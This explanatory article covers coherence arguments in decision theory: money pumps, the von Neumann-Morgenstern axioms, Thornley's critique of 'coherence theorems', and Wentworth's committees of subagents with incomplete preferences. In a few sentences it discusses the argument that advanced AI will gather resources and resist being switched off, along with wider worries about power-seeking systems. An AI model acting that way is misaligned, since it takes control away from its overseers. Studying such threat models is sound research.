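# Subagent coalitions, incomplete preferences and the reach of coherence theorems

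## What is a coherence argument, and what would it mean for an agent to be a committee?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and of how they ought to choose given what they want and believe. An agent is anything that picks between options, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Coherence arguments start from the observation that someone can lead an agent with certain patterns of preference, one acceptable offer at a time, to a result it likes less than one it could have had for nothing. The conclusion is that an agent that never suffers such losses must act as if it attached a number (a utility) to every outcome and always chose the option with the highest average utility. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used this reasoning to forecast how very capable systems will behave.

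A coherence argument treats the agent as one chooser with one set of preferences. That description may not fit a company with a divided board, a person torn between wants, or a machine whose parts pursue separate goals. Whether the argument's conclusion still holds for such agents depends on fine distinctions about preference.

### Preference, indifference and the preferential gap

The basic comparison is whether the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. Asking this in both directions yields three relations: strict preference, indifference and a preferential gap. The definitions of the first two follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), and the definition of the third follows Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

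- The agent strictly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y and does not rank Y at least as high as X.
- The agent is indifferent between X and Y if it ranks each at least as high as the other.
- The agent has a preferential gap between X and Y if it ranks neither at least as high as the other.

Gustafsson's example of a preferential gap is an apple and an orange whose qualities are so different that a person cannot compare them. This person looks just like someone who is indifferent, since either of them might pick either fruit. A small improvement to one option distinguishes the two people. An agent that is indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollars will want whichever pot gets an eleventh. In an example from the literature, someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra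 dollar, in which case they have a gap. Gustafsson calls a slightly better version of an option a sweetening (A+) and a slightly worse version a souring (A−).

The test assumes that an agent's rankings fit together. If such an agent is indifferent between A and B and prefers A+ to A, it must also prefer A+ to B. An agent that lacks this last preference is therefore not indifferent between A and B. The inference can fail when the rankings don't fit together. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three. Suppose this drinker likes sweet coffee and is indifferent between cups that taste the same. The drinker then prefers three lumps to one, but not three to two. The test would report a gap between one lump and two, even though the drinker is indifferent between them. *Small amendment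 arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) works out exactly which rationality conditions must hold before tests of this family reveal a gap. It also argues that the tests need not show any obstacle to choosing rationally.

Whether preferences can have gaps depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices, which rules out gaps because a person who faces two options always ends up with one of them. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, which allows gaps because a person can pick an option without having judged it better. The distinction matters in AI training, where people who rate answers must generally name a winner and cannot report that two answers are incomparable, so the data omit any gaps in their judgements. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*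 (2025) criticises this practice.

### Expected utility and its four axioms

Most choices are between risks. Decision theorists model a risky option as a lottery, a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … 

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a traveller choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, the utility of Bangkok must be 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The endpoints are arbitrary. Utilities of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would describe the same preferences, because Bangkok is still three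 quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

An expected utility maximiser is an agent whose choices all fit this formula for some utility function u. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit the formula exactly when they satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: the agent has no preferential gaps. It must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, or else be indifferent.
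- Transitivity: rankings carry over. Anyone who ranks Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, ranks Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into two options, with the same probability, does not change their order. Anyone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers a coin flip between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin flip between Bangkok and staying at home.
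- Continuity: no outcome is so bad that a small enough chance of it outweighs every modest benefit. People cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, although they might die on the way.

Each of the four rules is open to dispute. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think rationality governs the judgements people hold but does not require them to have a judgement about everything. A common weaker requirement is that an agent's preferences should at least be extendible, meaning that someone could fill the gaps without breaking the other rules.

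### A money pump, with prices

The most discussed coherence argument is against cyclic preferences. Gustafsson illustrates it with a story set in 1955. A dean has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank means only slightly less salary, but prefers C to A, because the difference in salary is large. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract, is $60 poorer, and would pay to swap it for C again.

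This version only works on a candidate who does not look ahead. One who knows the whole sequence can reason backwards from the last offer. The candidate would pay to move from B to A, so taking B would mean ending up with A and less money, and the candidate would rather stop at C. The candidate therefore pays only once, for a contract they prefer to the one they started with, and the dean's scheme fails.

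Gustafsson fixes this by putting the fee first. The dean offers to end the meeting for $20, with the candidate keeping A. If the candidate declines, the dean will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if the candidate declines that too, he will offer to swap A for C. The candidate would accept that last offer, so declining B leads to C. Since the candidate prefers B to C, they would take B, so declining to pay the fee leads to B. As long as the candidate prefers A to B by more than $20, paying the fee looks better, and the candidate's foresight leads them to pay $20 for a contract they could have kept for free by declining every offer.

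A case like this is an argument about preferences only if the agent knows every offer in advance, since losing money to a better-informed trader shows only ignorance. It also matters whether the agent's preferences compel each step. A money pump is forcing if they do, and non-forcing if they permit every step but leave the agent free to do something else at one or more of them. The simplest pump against an agent with preferential gaps is non-forcing, which is one reason completeness is harder to defend with a money pump than the ban on circular preferences.

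The classic money pump also doesn't work against every violation of transitivity. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that it works only against cycles of strict preference. A coffee drinker who is indifferent between cups with neighbouring amounts of sugar but prefers three lumps to one violates transitivity without having such a cycle, and a pump for that case must also use lotteries.

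In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) describes a money pump for agents that violate independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin flip must first go the person's way, so independence forbids this combination of preferences. In the pump, a switch selects between the certain $1 million and the 90% gamble, and it starts on the $1 million. Before the coin flip, a person with these preferences pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If play continues after the flip, the person pays another penny to move it back. Whichever way the coin lands, the person would have saved money by leaving the switch alone. The axiom is still disputed, and *On The Independence Axiom*,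 a forum post from March 2026, argues that agents can drop independence without becoming exploitable.

### From pumps to a forecast about AI

Yudkowsky calls the general mistake in these cases a dominated strategy, a course of action whose result is worse, by the agent's own preferences, than that of another the agent knew was available. He imagines someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. Offered 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails in exchange for one apple, this person values the offer at 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples and accepts, for a sure loss of 0.2 apples. Someone whose probabilities add up to only 0.9 would value an offer of 1.1 apples whatever happens at 0.99 apples, and so would keep the one apple and miss a sure gain of 0.1 apples. This strategy is also dominated, even though no swindler has taken anything from the person.

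With these terms the coherence argument about AI takes a simple form.

1. An agent that is not an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as expected utility maximisers.

Yudkowsky qualifies the second premise. Perfect coherence requires too much computation in complicated problems, so a real machine will fall short of it. But a machine much more capable than its observers will still look coherent to them, because they will not be able to spot the lapses.

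People care about the conclusion because it seems to imply that an agent has reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. Both make high-scoring outcomes more likely for a system that maximises the expected value of some function of the state of the world. But the argument alone doesn't establish that an agent is such a system, because a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the agent actually does and 0 to everything else fits any behaviour, even that of a robot that only twitches. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies that an observer's ability to rationalise a string of actions does not make the agent coherent, because the arguments constrain behaviour together with the agent's internal preferences. On this reading, they describe a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, which is a weaker claim than the numbered conclusion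 and easier to believe. *Utility Engineering* (2025) uses the same definitions of completeness, transitivity and expected utility to measure the preferences of large language models.

### The agent as a committee

Agents with several parts pose a problem for the first premise. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) proposes modeling some agents as committees. Each member, or subagent, has its own utility function, and a rule combines the members' preferences into a single course of action. In Wentworth's example, one member wants pepperoni on the pizza, the other wants mushrooms, and the committee changes its order only if neither member objects. It therefore won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. The committee is not indifferent between the two, because an indifferent agent would make either swap if it were free. Wentworth applies the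 model to financial markets and, more speculatively, to the human mind.

A committee of consistent members can still be inconsistent, depending on how it combines their preferences. Suppose three members rank the dean's three contracts. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but under majority voting the committee prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two votes to one. These preferences are circular, like the job candidate's, so the dean can collect his fees from the committee too. If one member decides alone, the committee has that member's utility function. A committee can also maximise a fixed weighted sum of its members' utilities, which makes it an expected utility maximiser if the members agree on the probabilities.

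Somebody has to choose the weights, because utilities have no common unit. Two travellers may both place Bangkok three quarters of the way up a utility scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff, even if one would love to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. We can't tell from their utility functions whose holiday matters more.

It is easy to run together three questions about such a committee:

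- Can anyone exploit it? That would mean leading it, through offers it accepts with full knowledge of what is coming, to pay for something it could have kept.
- Does it forgo sure gains? Suppose one trade would give the first member 3 units of utility and cost the second member 1, while another trade would do the reverse. If the members vote on the trades separately and each has a veto, both trades fail. Taken together, they would have left each member 2 units better off. The committee has lost nothing that it had, and has still done worse than it could.
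- Does it have one utility function? The pizza committee fails the small-improvement test, since the pepperoni lover will not give way for a mushroom pizza and a cent, nor the mushroom lover for a pepperoni pizza and a cent.

In these terms, the first premise of the coherence argument is that a committee without a single utility function must be open to exploitation or pass up sure gains. A committee with vetoes is the obvious candidate for a counterexample.

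## Do any theorems show that an agent without a utility function can be exploited?

The coherence argument's first premise is that agents other than expected utility maximisers are liable to pursue dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) examined the "coherence theorems" that writers on AI have often cited as proof of this premise, and concluded that none of them establishes it.

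| Result | Starting point | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries that satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity | The agent acts as an expected utility maximiser |
| Savage | Complete and transitive preferences over acts, plus further conditions | The same, with the probabilities worked out from the preferences |
| Bolker-Jeffrey | Complete and transitive preferences over propositions, plus further conditions | Probabilities and utilities that fit the preferences |
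| Cox | Conditions on degrees of belief | Degrees of belief behave like probabilities |
| Dutch book theorems | Beliefs that break the rules of probability or of updating | Someone can offer the agent bets that guarantee a loss |
| Complete class theorem | A utility for every action in every circumstance | Any undominated plan maximises expected utility for some probabilities |

Only the Dutch book and complete class theorems concern losses. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book theorems are about beliefs. The other four results assume complete preferences, so they can't show what happens to an agent with incomplete preferences.

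### Theorems about preferences

The von Neumann-Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker-Jeffrey results are representation theorems, which identify the patterns of preference that fit a formula. They don't involve trades or losses. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem implies that the pizza committee has no utility function, but it doesn't show whether the committee will be worse off as a result.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as on a roulette wheel. In 1954, Leonard Savage began with acts, each of which has some outcome in every possible state of the world. Carrying an umbrella, for instance, leaves a person dry if it rains and needlessly burdened if it doesn't. If an agent's preferences over acts satisfy Savage's axioms, an observer can work out both its probabilities and its utilities from those preferences. Bolker and Jeffrey dropped the division into acts, states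 and outcomes, and let the agent rank propositions by how much it would like them to be true.

An agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still make dominated choices. Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, describes one that is willing to swap an act for another that is certain to turn out worse. A lottery over the positive whole numbers shows how. Suppose no number is likelier than any other. Savage's system requires probabilities to add up only over finitely many events, so every number can have probability zero even though one of them is certain to come up. One ticket pays $1 whatever happens. Another pays $1 plus a bonus of $1/n if the number n comes up, so it always pays more. But the first thousand numbers have a combined probability of zero, and every later number carries a bonus of less than a tenth of a cent. The same reasoning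 works for the first million numbers, or any other finite number of them, so the expected bonus is smaller than any positive amount and must be zero. An agent that values each dollar equally is therefore indifferent between the tickets and willing to trade the better one for the worse.

Savage used dominance only as an informal motivation for two of his axioms, as Baccelli and Hartmann note in *The Sure-Thing Principle*. A forum post from April 2026, *Savage's axioms make dominated acts EU maxima*, extends Wakker's result. Given an extra axiom of set theory and outcomes that can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, it proves that ties between an act and one that dominates it arise for every probability assignment that Savage's axioms yield over all sets of states. The post also notes that a tie is not yet a money pump. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) lists several ways to block the construction,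 such as adding dominance as an axiom or requiring probabilities to add up over infinite sequences of events. The second remedy leaves some sets of states without a probability, so the theory no longer covers every conceivable act. The construction shows that Savage's theorem is not about avoiding losses, but it is a poor guide to how real machines will fail because, as Wakker showed, the problem disappears for acts with finitely many outcomes.

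### Theorems about beliefs

Cox's theorem gives conditions under which degrees of belief must work like probabilities. It involves no preferences and no penalties.

The Dutch book theorems do involve penalties. One generalises the example of the coin bettor whose probabilities added up to more than 100%. It shows that a bookmaker can construct a set of bets that guarantees a loss for anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. Another covers changes of belief. The standard rule, conditionalisation, is that after learning E, an agent's new probability for H should be its old probability for H and E together, divided by its old probability for E. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from anyone who follows a different rule.

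These results constrain how an agent prices bets when it values all the stakes on a single scale, such as money, but they don't require it to value everything on that scale. The members of the pizza committee could agree on the exact probability that the delivery will be late, and update it perfectly during the evening, but that wouldn't help them choose a topping.

### The complete class theorem

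The complete class theorem, which grew out of the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, comes closest to the premise. Suppose someone is going out and doesn't know whether it will rain. The table gives the utility of each action in each kind of weather.

| Action | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Carry an umbrella | 8 | 4 |
| Carry nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Wear a raincoat | 3 | 5 |

The raincoat is a dominated choice. Neither of the other actions beats it in both kinds of weather, but tossing a coin to decide between the umbrella and nothing gives an average of 4 in the rain and 7 in the dry, compared with the raincoat's 3 and 5.

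It is also the one action that no belief about the weather could justify. If the probability of rain is p, the expected utilities are:

- umbrella: 8p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 4p
- nothing: 10(1 − p) = 10 − 10p
- raincoat: 3p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 2p

The raincoat is at least as good as the umbrella only if p is 1/6 or less, and at least as good as carrying nothing only if p is 5/8 or more. No value of p meets both conditions. The umbrella is best if p is above 3/7, and carrying nothing is best if p is below that.

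The theorem generalises this pattern and also allows for observations, such as a weather forecast. Each row of the table then becomes a plan like "carry an umbrella if the forecast is for rain, and otherwise carry nothing". With finitely many plans and circumstances, and coin tosses allowed, a plan is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every circumstance a positive chance. So an agent that avoids dominated plans will act as though it had probabilities, even if it didn't start with any.

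But the theorem takes the numbers in the table as given. As Thornley points out, it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Writing a single number in each cell assumes that the agent can rank every outcome against every other. Averaging the numbers assumes even more, since a coin toss between 8 and 0 is worth 4 only on a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility scale.

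The pizza committee can't fill in such a table because its members value the pizzas differently. Pepperoni might be worth 1 to one member and 0 to the other, and mushroom the reverse. Giving each pizza a single number would settle a disagreement that the committee has not settled. The theorem shows that an agent with utilities must act as if it had probabilities, but leaves open whether an agent must have utilities.

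### Where the claim came from

Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*. Omohundro aimed to derive the von Neumann-Morgenstern result from the absence of vulnerabilities, rather than simply assume the axioms. A vulnerability is a way for a system to lose resources without any benefit.

Thornley finds two errors in the derivation. Omohundro overlooks completeness, and so treats an agent without circular preferences as if it had placed every outcome in a single order. The pizza committee, for example, prefers a pepperoni pizza and a cent to a pepperoni pizza alone, and a mushroom pizza and a cent to a mushroom pizza alone. These preferences aren't circular, but they form two separate rankings with no preference connecting them. Omohundro also overlooks continuity. He covers risky choices very briefly,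 in what he describes as a simpler variant of a 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green. But Green assumed all of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms except independence, and claimed only "a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence.

### Replies to Thornley

Several commenters objected to the title of Thornley's post, saying that every theorem has assumptions and that these theorems plainly bear on coherence. One compared the post to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting, on the grounds that someone might reject the assumptions of Arrow's theorem, which shows that no ranked voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Thornley answered that, whatever people call these results, none of them has the premise as its conclusion.

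Another critic gave a small theorem that does start from exploitation. Suppose an agent has a price for every swap, where a negative price means it wants compensation. Suppose also that no chain of swaps that returns it to its starting point costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from X to Y, and pay again to go from Y to Z, it must demand compensation to go from Z back to X. The job candidate who deals with the dean violates the second assumption, because one round of swaps costs the candidate $60.

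Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much weaker than requiring a utility function. A pizza committee that demands a dollar for a swap in either direction has a preferential gap, but its preferences aren't circular, since swapping there and back would earn it two dollars.

One commenter made a more substantial reply, granting that the theorems assume completeness but arguing that this is a mild assumption. The commenter challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent and economically useful system that had incomplete preferences but didn't seem foolish. Others offered Wentworth's model of financial markets as an example. The commenter liked it, but suspected that a market that could trade across time would look more like an expected utility maximiser.

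Completeness looks like a stronger assumption when thinking takes time. An agent might have to think a hundred times as long to close the last few gaps in its preferences. If it closed them arbitrarily to save time, it might create a cycle, and a trader could then exploit it where none could before. This doesn't prove that capable agents will keep their gaps, but it means completeness needs its own argument. The usual one is Gustafsson's money pump, which Thornley thinks an agent can escape by considering the options it has already turned down.

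### Bales on avoiding exploitation

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also rejects the coherence argument, but for a different reason. He treats preferences as dispositions to choose, and suspects that the money pump for completeness works when they are understood that way. He objects instead that nobody has found a money pump for continuity.

The closest thing to such a theorem concerns an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would never risk C for a chance at A when it could have B for certain. Assume that it also prefers A minus a penny to B. Then it will pay a penny to remove any risk of C, whether 10%, 1%, 0.01% or smaller, from a gamble that otherwise yields A. The agent gets something for its penny each time, so the loss is not guaranteed, though the payments may look foolish. Bales imagines a system that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely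 bad, and would therefore pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of it. Even this system might be hard to swindle, because if a stranger promised it an infinite benefit for £100, it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether the £100 had a better use.

The argument could survive without continuity, because formal models exist for agents that lack it, and even for agents that also lack completeness. But these models may allow so much that they predict very little. Bales thinks it more promising to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption and admit that arguments from exploitation don't justify it.

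He also doubts that advanced AI systems will be free of exploitable preferences. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet their companies survive in highly competitive markets. To run a money pump, someone must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and control the goods involved. Such a person could often gain more through fraud or threats, and having a utility function doesn't protect an agent from either.

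Removing exploitable preferences also has drawbacks. It takes effort that developers could spend on improving the agent's other skills, and exact expected utility maximisation is computationally intractable if the agent describes the world in enough detail. An AI system designing its own successor faces another drawback. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor without the cycle must lack one of those preferences. A successor that preferred A to C would pay to swap C for A, which its designer would regard as paying to make things worse.

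Bales concludes that exploitation probably pushes advanced systems some way towards expected utility maximisation, especially in situations that they meet often or in which someone is likely to exploit them. Such systems could still keep some gaps in their preferences permanently.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Even a successful theorem might reveal little about what an agent will do. Bales describes someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. These preferences look circular, but the person may value a banana more than an apple at the time of the first swap, a carrot more than a banana at the second, and an apple more than a carrot at the third. If the description of each outcome includes the time, the cycle disappears.

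Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a utility function U(h, a) that fits even a twitching robot. Here h is the history of the world so far and a is the agent's next action, so the function can reward the agent at every step for doing what it would have done anyway.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms can't exclude this utility function. Independence and continuity concern lotteries, and an observer who watches a single history sees no lotteries. That leaves transitivity, which the observer can satisfy by ranking the history that occurred above all others.

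The axioms rule out more behavior if utility can depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. After three swaps, the dean's candidate has the same contract and less money. No utility function over contracts and money can explain that choice by someone who likes money. But people also care about the past, such as whether someone kept a promise. A useful theorem must therefore restrict what utility can depend on, and the axioms don't justify choosing one restriction over another.

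For AI systems, defenders of the coherence argument appeal to training. If developers score a system by its results, training will weed out behaviour that runs in circles, along with any odd preference for it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's logic, but argues that if it is actually useful to model a system as an expected utility maximiser, the system's behaviour will seem goal-directed. Shah agrees that nobody would deliberately build an intelligent machine that only twitched, but objects that this is a fact about builders, which no coherence theorem contains. The two sides are close here. If training makes a system care only about results, the familiar worries about systems seeking power and resources follow, but the argument then depends on what training does.

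In May 2026 the debate turned to systems that people might want to use. In one example, a program trades only for profit. A second program has a utility of 1 when it copies the first program's legal trades or makes no trade where the first would break the law, and 0 otherwise. The second program maximises expected utility, and it obeys the law even when breaking it would be more profitable. Chess programs are a simpler example. They play far better than any human but consider only legal moves, and never try to win by taking over another computer.

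Whether developers will build such systems depends on cost and competition. Training a program to respect the law is harder than training it to make money, because profits can be measured daily while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers could train the profit seeker first and then the law-abiding copy, for perhaps twice the price. This becomes dangerous if the profit seeker can do serious harm before the copy is ready.

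## How can a committee with vetoes be consistent and yet have no utility function?

A committee can work without a utility function if its members score the options separately and nobody adds up the scores. The pizza committee in *Why Subagents?* chooses among four pizzas. Suppose each member gets a utility of 1 from a pizza with its favourite topping and 0 from any other pizza.

| Pizza | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
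|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the veto rule, the committee accepts a swap only if neither member's number falls. It will swap a plain pizza for any of the others, and a pepperoni or mushroom pizza for one with both toppings. Wentworth draws these preferences as a graph with arrows from worse pizzas to better ones. No path of arrows connects pepperoni and mushroom, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it has.

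To run the dean's scheme on this committee, a trader would have to bring it back to its original pizza with less money. If both members like money, this would leave both worse off than at the start. But a member's utility can't be lower at the end unless some swap lowered it, and the member would have vetoed that swap. The same reasoning applies to any number of members and any sequence of offers.

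The committee refuses to swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, so no single utility function can describe its choices. If the two had different utilities, the committee would swap the lower for the higher, and if they had the same utility, it would make either swap for free.

An observer can still write down what Wentworth calls a weak utility function. Because the arrows never form a circle, the observer can list the pizzas so that every arrow points forward, and number them by position: plain 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2, both 3. These numbers correctly predict every preference the committee has, but they also wrongly predict that it prefers mushroom to pepperoni. A list with those two reversed would fit just as well. Wentworth objects that this method treats the missing preference as one nobody has discovered yet, when the committee would refuse to swap either pizza for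 the other.

A committee with a plain pizza will accept pepperoni or mushroom, whichever someone offers first, but the veto rule doesn't determine which it chooses if both offers arrive together. The committee may also pass up packages of trades that would benefit both members, which later led Wentworth to doubt that such committees would last.

### How many members does it take?

Wentworth claims that, in general, a committee with vetoes can reproduce any preferences without circles. The claim rests on a fact about orderings, which *Planarity and dimension I* (2025) uses to define the dimension of an order. If an agent has a gap between X and Y, two complete rankings respect all its preferences, one with X above Y and the other with Y above X. If we give each of these rankings, for every gap, to a committee member, the members agree wherever the agent has a preference, and at least two of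 them disagree wherever it has a gap.

This recipe usually produces more members than necessary. The smallest number that works is the order dimension of the preferences. It is two for the pizza graph, since a committee with only one member would have no gaps in its preferences.

Adding onions gives an order that needs three members. Suppose the available pizzas have either one or two of the three toppings, and the agent prefers one pizza to another only if it has everything on the other pizza and something more. The agent then has these gaps, among others:

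- pepperoni against mushroom and onion
- mushroom against pepperoni and onion
- onion against pepperoni and mushroom

For each gap, some member must rank the single topping above the pair, or the committee would accept the pair in exchange. No member can do this for two of the gaps. Suppose a member ranked pepperoni above mushroom and onion, and mushroom above pepperoni and onion. The member can't object to adding onions, because the agent always accepts an extra topping. So its utilities would have to satisfy

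u(pepperoni) > u(mushroom and onion) ≥ u(mushroom) > u(pepperoni and onion) ≥ u(pepperoni),

which is impossible. The committee therefore needs at least three members, and three are enough if each cares about a different topping.

The pattern extends to any number of toppings. *Concepts of Dimension for Convex Geometries* (2023) notes that it appears among the sets with one element and the sets that lack only one. If ten toppings are available, an agent choosing among such pizzas therefore needs ten members. Orders without the three-topping pattern can also require large committees. Hodor, Micek and Trotter (2026), in *On dimension of posets excluding a standard example*, construct such orders over n options that need a number of members that grows at least as fast as n^(1/3)/log n.

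With finitely many options, the committee is always finite, but it may be too large to be a useful model. If an agent compares options on five features, the committee needs at most five members, however many options there are, but it could need an enormous number if the agent has arbitrary preferences over every possible state of the world.

### Path dependence and hidden state

Some agents appear to have circular preferences because an observer has left something out of the description. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, DC, but prefers Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. An observer who records only the two cities sees a contradiction. Wentworth removes it by splitting a city into separate states according to where the traveller came from. If we split both cities, two members can represent the preferences:

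| Full state | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, from DC | 0 | 2 |
| New York, from DC | 1 | 3 |
| New York, from Philadelphia | 2 | 0 |
| Boston, from Philadelphia | 3 | 1 |

Going from Boston to New York raises both numbers for a traveller from DC and lowers both for a traveller from Philadelphia. Between a traveller from DC and one from Philadelphia, one number is always higher and the other lower, so the committee leaves the two unranked. This is correct because no trip between New York and Boston can change where the traveller came from.

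The agent's starting point is a hidden state, a variable that affects its choices but is not among the things it chooses between. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, whose hidden state is the distribution of wealth among its traders. Suppose one investor always keeps 80% of their wealth in shares, another always keeps 20%, and they have $100 between them. If each has $50, together they hold $40 + $10 = $50 in shares. If past gains and losses have left the bolder investor with $75 and the cautious one with $25, they hold $60 + $5 = $65. Prices and total wealth may be the same in both cases, but the market holds a different portfolio. Economists say such a market has no representative agent, meaning that no single investor with a fixed utility function would make the same choices. The problem would disappear if both investors kept the same percentage of their wealth in shares, because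 their total holdings would not depend on how the money was divided between them.

The market can't choose between the two distributions of wealth either. The richer investor will not hand $25 back, and the poorer one would not have given it up voluntarily. But the market can still trade with outsiders. If someone offers to buy five shares, the investors will accept if they can divide the sale and the proceeds between them so that neither is worse off.

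### Committees that face risk

Wentworth's argument covers only choices whose outcomes are certain. He conjectured that something similar holds under uncertainty and called this a wide-open problem, but economists had already solved a large part of it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in 1944 that a theory without completeness was possible and would involve a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they didn't develop it. Robert Aumann did so in a limited way in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He looked for a single function that gives one lottery a higher expected value than another whenever the agent prefers it, and gives them equal values whenever the agent is indifferent. As with Wentworth's weak utility function, the agent's preferences can't always be recovered from the function. The sum of the pizza members' utilities is such a function, with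 values of 0 for plain, 1 for pepperoni, 1 for mushroom and 2 for both. It respects all the committee's preferences, but the two 1s don't show that the committee has a gap between pepperoni and mushroom rather than being indifferent.

A full description needs the whole set of utilities. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that such a set exists under nearly the same conditions as the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, with completeness removed. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the conditions exactly when there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

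p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under p. This is a committee with vetoes whose members agree on the probabilities. The theorem requires that:

- the agent's rankings are transitive, and it ranks every lottery at least as high as itself
- its preferences satisfy independence
- its preferences are continuous, in the sense that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as the matching lottery in another, and the sequences approach p and q, then p is at least as good as q
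- the possible prizes form a compact metric space, a technical condition that holds for any finite list of prizes and for amounts of money between fixed limits

A committee satisfies independence because mixing the same third lottery into two others doesn't change the order of their expected utilities for any member, so a member who had no objection before has none afterwards. The hard part of the proof is showing that every preference relation meeting the conditions comes from some committee. That committee may need infinitely many members, even with only four possible prizes.

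The members can also share one utility function and disagree about the probabilities. The economist Truman Bewley developed this model in the 1980s. The agent has a set of priors, which are probability assignments it considers reasonable, and it prefers a new option only if that option is better under all of them. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that the agent stays with the status quo unless it prefers something else. Suppose a bet pays $10 if a bridge opens on time, and the agent's priors put the chance of this between 30% and 50%. If the agent values every dollar equally, the bet is worth between $3 and $5 to it. It will buy the bet for less than $3 and sell it for more than $5, but do neither at prices in between. An expected utility maximiser with the same attitude to money would switch from buying to selling at a single price.

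*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) proves a general version of Bewley's result. Besides transitivity, independence and a continuity condition, it assumes that the agent prefers some options to others, can compare any two options whose results don't depend on the unknown facts, and ranks one option at least as high as another if its result is at least as good in every case. The paper compares the role of a default to criminal law, where the court acquits unless the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A civil court has no such default and must find for one side even when the evidence is unclear. The paper models this kind of forced choice with a second, complete set of preferences, which ranks options by their worst expected result across the priors.

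These results answer only part of Wentworth's question. In Dubra and colleagues' theorem the members differ in what they want, and in Bewley's model they differ in what they believe, but members of real committees often differ in both. The theorems also assume independence. Wentworth conjectured that any system nobody can exploit under uncertainty behaves like a committee, and a proof would have to start from the assumption that nobody can exploit the system.

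### A prize in one of two boxes

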